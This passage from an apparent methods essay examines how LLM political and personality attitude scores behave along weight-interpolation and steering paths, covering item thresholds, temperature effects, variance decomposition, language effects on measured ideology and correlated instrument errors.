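S(α) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(α)

where pᵢ is the probability of agreeing with item i and n is the number of items. If every item flips abruptly, S(α) is just the share of thresholds below α, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on which items the questionnaire contains. With sixteen of the twenty thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, the attitude would seem to switch suddenly in the middle of the path.

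Repeating the questionnaire at the midpoint distinguishes the two cases. The model whose items switch abruptly gives the same twenty answers every time. The model whose items shift gradually changes about half of its answers from one run to the next, and its total score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

There is some evidence that thresholds on a weight path can differ between questions. The model midway between the direct and thinking models entered thinking mode much more often on school arithmetic than on competition problems. Opinions may be more closely linked. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on one political topic can shift a model's stance on unrelated ones. If the same change in the weights shifts several opinions, their thresholds may be close together, making the average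 score change more steeply.

Sudden jumps are easier to see in some scores than in others. The 44-item Big Five questionnaire has only eight to ten items per trait, so a single item that jumped from 1 to 5 would move the trait score by about half a point. A few such jumps should be visible among the twenty coefficients that Sun and colleagues tested. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis averaged thousands of texts for each score, which would hide almost any jump.

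The film-review experiment partly answers this objection, because the next-word probabilities after "The movie was" also changed steadily along the path. Averaging over prompts can't explain that result, though the result covers only one prompt.

### Always taking the likeliest answer

Some ways of recording answers create the opposite problem, making a smooth change look abrupt. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing with an item rise in a straight line from −1 to 1 along a path, so that the probability rises from 27 to 73 per cent. A setting called temperature, T, controls how randomly a model chooses its words by dividing the log-odds by T. At T = 0.5, the probability rises from 12 to 88 per cent along the same path. In the limit as T approaches 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so agreement jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at the midpoint.

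A temperature of zero is common in political research because it makes answers easier to reproduce. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used it to question 43 models. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) used it on models they had fine-tuned to hold five different political positions.

The two distortions can also cancel. If the probabilities for twenty items all change gradually but cross 50 per cent at different coefficients, each answer flips abruptly at temperature zero, and the average again climbs in steps of 0.05. A straight line at temperature zero can therefore come from either gradual or abrupt changes in opinion, and repeating the questionnaire no longer helps because the answers hardly vary. Recording the probability of each answer option avoids both distortions.

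### Five models that all score 3

The models at the two ends of a path might score 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the midpoint model might score 3. At least five kinds of model could score 3.

| Midpoint model | Mean | Variance between items | Variance between repeats | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 3 to everything | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Always answers 1 to half the items and 5 to the rest | 3 | 4 | 0 | Strong opinions that differ by topic |
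| Answers 1 or 5 at random to each item | 3 | 0 | 4 | Opinions that change when asked again |
| Argues for both extremes within each answer | 3 | 0 | 0 | Contradictions in the text |
| Declines to answer, and the scorer records 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Refusals |

The two variances add up to the total variance of the answers. If the total is 4, the model gives extreme answers, and the split between the two variances shows whether its opinions are mixed but stable or simply unstable. Neither variance distinguishes a moderate answer from a contradictory or evasive one, so someone has to examine the text. Paschalides and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the probability that two statements by different politicians contradict each other. A researcher could also run it on pairs of sentences from one answer.

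The choice of response format matters here. Aldahoul and colleagues coded answers to 46 survey questions as +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, then used the variance of each respondent's answers to measure ideological inconsistency. The average was 0.60 for the language models, compared with 0.79 for the median American voter and 0.61 for strong partisans. But if every answer is +1 or −1 and their mean is m, the variance is always

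1 − m²

so it contains no information beyond the mean. A variance of 0.60 means that 82 per cent of the answers fall on one side, and 0.79 means that 73 per cent do. A midpoint model with a mean of zero would have a variance of 1 whether it was moderate, mixed or answering at random, because a two-option question doesn't allow a moderate answer.

Their conversation data show that a third option, neutral, can distinguish models with almost the same average lean. They replayed 1,019 real political conversations through several models and had a panel of three other models classify each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral. (The judges agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.) In the 883 conversations with valid ratings from all three judges, the net liberal lean was 6.3 points for the original GPT replies and 7.1 for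 Grok 4.1 Fast. However, Grok gave more liberal replies and more conservative ones, taking a side in 34 per cent of its replies, compared with 19 per cent for GPT. If liberal counts as 1, neutral as 0 and conservative as −1, the variance is 0.19 for GPT and 0.33 for Grok.

No weight-interpolation study of attitudes seems to report variances like these at the midpoint. In the film-review experiment, a score of 0.5 could mean that every continuation was neutral, or that half were positive and half negative. The next-word probabilities are some evidence of a mixture, since favourable words gradually replaced unfavourable ones. At the midpoint, the model presumably continued "The movie was" sometimes with praise and sometimes with complaints, and it may seldom have called the film average.

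### Linear logits allow either kind of midpoint

The first-order argument doesn't settle which kind of midpoint to expect. If the logits are linear in the weights, the midpoint model's logits are the averages of the two end models' logits. The probability of answer k is then proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends:

p_mid(k) ∝ √(p_A(k) · p_B(k))

The result depends on how the end models rate the answers they rarely give. The table covers two pairs of models but shows only the low-scoring model from each pair, because the high-scoring one is its mirror image.

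| Probability of each answer, % | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded pair: low-scoring end | 57.0 | 34.6 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Graded pair: midpoint | 5.4 | 24.4 | 40.3 | 24.4 | 5.4 |
| All-or-nothing pair: low-scoring end | 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All-or-nothing pair: midpoint | 36.4 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 36.4 |

Both low-scoring models average about 1.5, and both midpoints average exactly 3. The graded midpoint is moderate, with a variance of 0.92, because its parents give more probability to answers near their most likely answer than to distant ones. The all-or-nothing midpoint is polarised, with a variance of 3.09, because its parents give every answer except the most likely one the same low probability. So even a model whose logits are linear in its weights needn't become moderate halfway between two extremes. A researcher can predict which kind of midpoint a linear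 network would have by checking the parents' probabilities before merging them.

### Contradictory midpoints in steered models

The published examples of contradictory midpoints come from steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, extracted such vectors for about two thousand characters from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then moved between pairs of characters in a straight line or along a curved route that stayed close to the vectors of other known characters.

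In one case they moved from a conflict-averse paediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer, and asked how the character would respond to public criticism from a colleague. Halfway along the straight line, the model wrote, "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism", and then argued each side in turn. At 0.3 of the way along that line, it began to push back, then broke off and proposed a more constructive discussion. Halfway along the curved route, it took a recognisable position between the paediatrician's and the lawyer's, saying it would calmly acknowledge the valid points and ask for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence.

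Xu and colleagues measured coherence as the average similarity between a character's replies over twenty turns of dialogue. For the fifty pairs whose curved routes departed most from a straight line, coherence fell from 0.72 at the endpoints to 0.43 at the midpoint of the straight route, but only to 0.66 at the midpoint of the curved one. Coherence did not dip where the two routes nearly coincided. This measure mainly detects replies that differ from one another. A model that contradicted itself in the same way every time could still score well, so the figures and the quoted answers are evidence of two different faults.

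These results are weak evidence about averaged weights. Steering in this experiment acted on one layer, whereas averaging changes weights throughout the network. The midpoint between two fine-tuned models is also usually closer to the original model than either of them is, and the original writes coherently. The method is more useful, because anyone could use it to collect the same dialogues and coherence scores from weight-interpolated models.

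A steered model could also keep a high opinion score after its text stops expressing an opinion. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), steering a model to the right at strength 2 produced a fluent defence of inheritance. At strength 2.5, the model produced a string of words such as "believe that support strongly believe that think". A scorer that looked for words of agreement might rate the second output as the stronger endorsement.

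### How steady is a political score?

Political opinions are a harder case, because a model's measured position can change without any change to its weights. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey instructions, for example by replacing "pretend you are a U.S. voter" with "imagine". The average kappa between the original and reworded answers was about 0.7, and they concluded that the positions were essentially invariant to wording. But if the two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.7 means that 15 per cent of answers changed, or about 14 of the 92 questions. If those changes were random in direction, they would typically shift the share of conservative answers by only four percentage points. The average may therefore be steady enough to plot even if many of the individual opinions behind it change with the wording.

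Using a different test had larger effects. Aldahoul and colleagues also had models vote on bills as members of Congress. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal on the voter survey, where it scored to the left of the average strong Democrat. Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. Moving from GLM's position to Phi's would therefore be a shift to the left on the bills and to the right on the survey.

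A model can even appear moderate because its answers don't depend on the question. The pretrained version of Mistral Nemo answered "Support" to every survey item when that option came first and "Oppose" to every item when the order was reversed, so Aldahoul and colleagues excluded it. Averaging its answers over both orders would have put it exactly in the centre.

The language of the questions also affects a model's score. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, four times each. On each axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order in Spanish or French compared with English, though some of these pairs had very similar scores. The general pattern held with new translations, but the size of some shifts, and sometimes their direction,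 depended on the wording and the questionnaire.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven models in fourteen languages, with eleven versions of the instructions. In the Aya-Expanse models, rewording had little effect within a language, but differences between languages were large. For the 32-billion-parameter version, social scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 language pairs. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a usable answer nearly sixty times as often in Russian as in English. The paper also describes earlier work by Röttger and colleagues, in which multiple-choice questions often led to neutral answers or refusals, while open questions drew out more right-leaning libertarian views.

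However, a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found very few significant differences between five western European languages on 239 policy statements. It also found that preference training in English alone shifted the models' opinions almost equally in all five. For a response curve, this equal shift matters more than agreement about the starting position, because measurement error distorts the curve's shape only if the error changes along the path. If asking in French adds the same amount to every score, the curve moves up or down but keeps its shape.

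Self-reported personality has similar problems. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits. The instructions defined 50 as neutrality or balance, but a study of interpolation needs to distinguish the two. The closed commercial models' self-ratings were fairly coherent, while those of the open models were noisier and more contradictory. Outside researchers can interpolate only between open models, so they are limited to the noisier self-ratings. Even the coherent self-ratings matched behaviour poorly, since models that rated themselves as precise still made up facts.

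### A test between left and right

Paschalides and colleagues built almost everything needed to test what lies halfway between two political opinions. They used rank-16 LoRA adapters to fine-tune three open models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B) to hold each of five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. The training text came from statements by 447 American politicians, whom they placed on the spectrum by the bills they had co-sponsored. Each model first learned a broadly left, right or centrist outlook and then a more specific position.

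The centre model makes it possible to test whether the average of the left-wing and right-wing models answers like a model trained on centrist text. It was trained on centrist politicians' statements and 800 centrist sentences written by GPT-4o, with positions such as bipartisan tax incentives for renewable energy. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* describes a similar trio, with a "depolarizing" model trained on synthetic answers that try to integrate left and right perspectives, but the weights are not available for averaging. No published study appears to have compared an average of left-wing and right-wing models with a centre model.

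A single ideology score would be nearly useless for answering this question. Paschalides and colleagues asked each model whether it would co-sponsor a thousand bills and converted its choices to a score from 0 (progressive left) to 1 (conservative right). The last column gives the score that averaging the two models' weights would produce if the score were linear in the weights.

| Base model | Left-wing | Right-wing | Centre | Average of left-wing and right-wing scores |
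|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.361 | 0.781 | 0.465 | 0.571 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.337 | 0.720 | 0.504 | 0.529 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.277 | 0.625 | 0.461 | 0.451 |

For Mistral and Llama-3, the merged model's predicted score is within 0.03 of the centre model's, but the merged and centre models could get those scores by supporting entirely different bills. The prompts also named the sponsor's party, so a model could get a left-wing or right-wing score by following party labels, without any view on the policy.

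A better test would compare complete distributions of answers. For each item, the distance between the merged model's answer probabilities p and the centre model's q is

½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The graded and all-or-nothing midpoints in the earlier example have the same mean, but the distance between them is 0.62. Open questions should accompany the scaled ones, since a moderate model would propose a compromise on energy policy while a mixed one would defend either regulation or the oil industry. Testing topics that the training text left out would help to show whether the models had learned more than a list of answers.

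The comparison also needs a model trained on the left-wing and right-wing texts shuffled together. For equal amounts of each, the gradient of the combined loss at the first training step is

½∇L_left + ½∇L_right

which is the average of the two separate gradients. If training stays close to this first-order behaviour, averaging the two finished models should give nearly the same weights as training on the shuffled text. A model that imitates shuffled text well is left-wing on some occasions and right-wing on others. The case for smooth directions therefore predicts that the merged model will resemble the shuffled one, and gives no particular reason for it to resemble the centre model. Neither parent learned to propose compromises, so averaging them may not produce any.

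Some details of the existing models would complicate the result. During training, the system prompt described every model, including the centrist one, as an entity with "a strong and unwavering political ideology". The models share this tendency toward conviction, so averaging should leave it at full strength. The centrist model was also trained on fewer question-and-answer pairs (2,093) than the left-wing model (3,743) or the right-wing one (4,728). A researcher would have to average the adapters' full updates, not their stored factors, and would also want to compare the merged model's answers with the original model's, because merging may simply have restored the original answers.

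### When several instruments agree

Those who think attitudes change smoothly can reply that the evidence comes from more than one instrument. If a questionnaire, a text classifier and a language-model judge all produce the same curve, it could be an artefact only if all three produced the same false shape, each in its own way.

This is a good reply to worries about the choice of items. The thresholds of 46 American survey questions are unlikely to be spread along a path in the same way as those of the 62 Political Compass statements, so if both gave a straight line, luck would be a poor explanation. It is a weaker reply to errors that the instruments share. Suppose each of n instruments has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

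σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

If the errors of five instruments have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores leaves 60 per cent of the error variance of a single instrument, and adding more instruments cannot reduce it below half. Damaged text could easily cause a shared error, because a questionnaire, a classifier and a judge might all score confused answers as neutral.

Agreement between instruments doesn't help distinguish moderate opinions from mixed ones. A model that argues for the left half the time and for the right the other half will get a middling average from any instrument that weights the two sides equally. Ten such instruments would all measure that average correctly, but a consistently moderate model would get the same score.

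Different measures of a model's attitudes have tended to match more closely in direction than in detail. Aldahoul and colleagues found a liberal lean in both survey answers and ordinary conversations, but the two didn't match issue by issue. In the merges of five personality vectors, vocabulary followed the requested traits much less closely than questionnaire scores did. There may also be more than one attitude to measure. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* finds that a single left-right axis can confuse left-leaning and right-leaning concepts, and uses four dimensions instead. A model could stay in the centre of the single axis while its economic views moved left and its social views moved right.

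A claim about the shape of a change should therefore be based on the curve for each item as well as the average. A useful summary of each curve is the share of the path over which agreement rises from 10 to 90 per cent. For an item whose log-odds rise at a constant rate from −3 to 3, that share is 73 per cent. For each of the twenty abrupt items about taxation it would be close to zero, although their average is a straight line.
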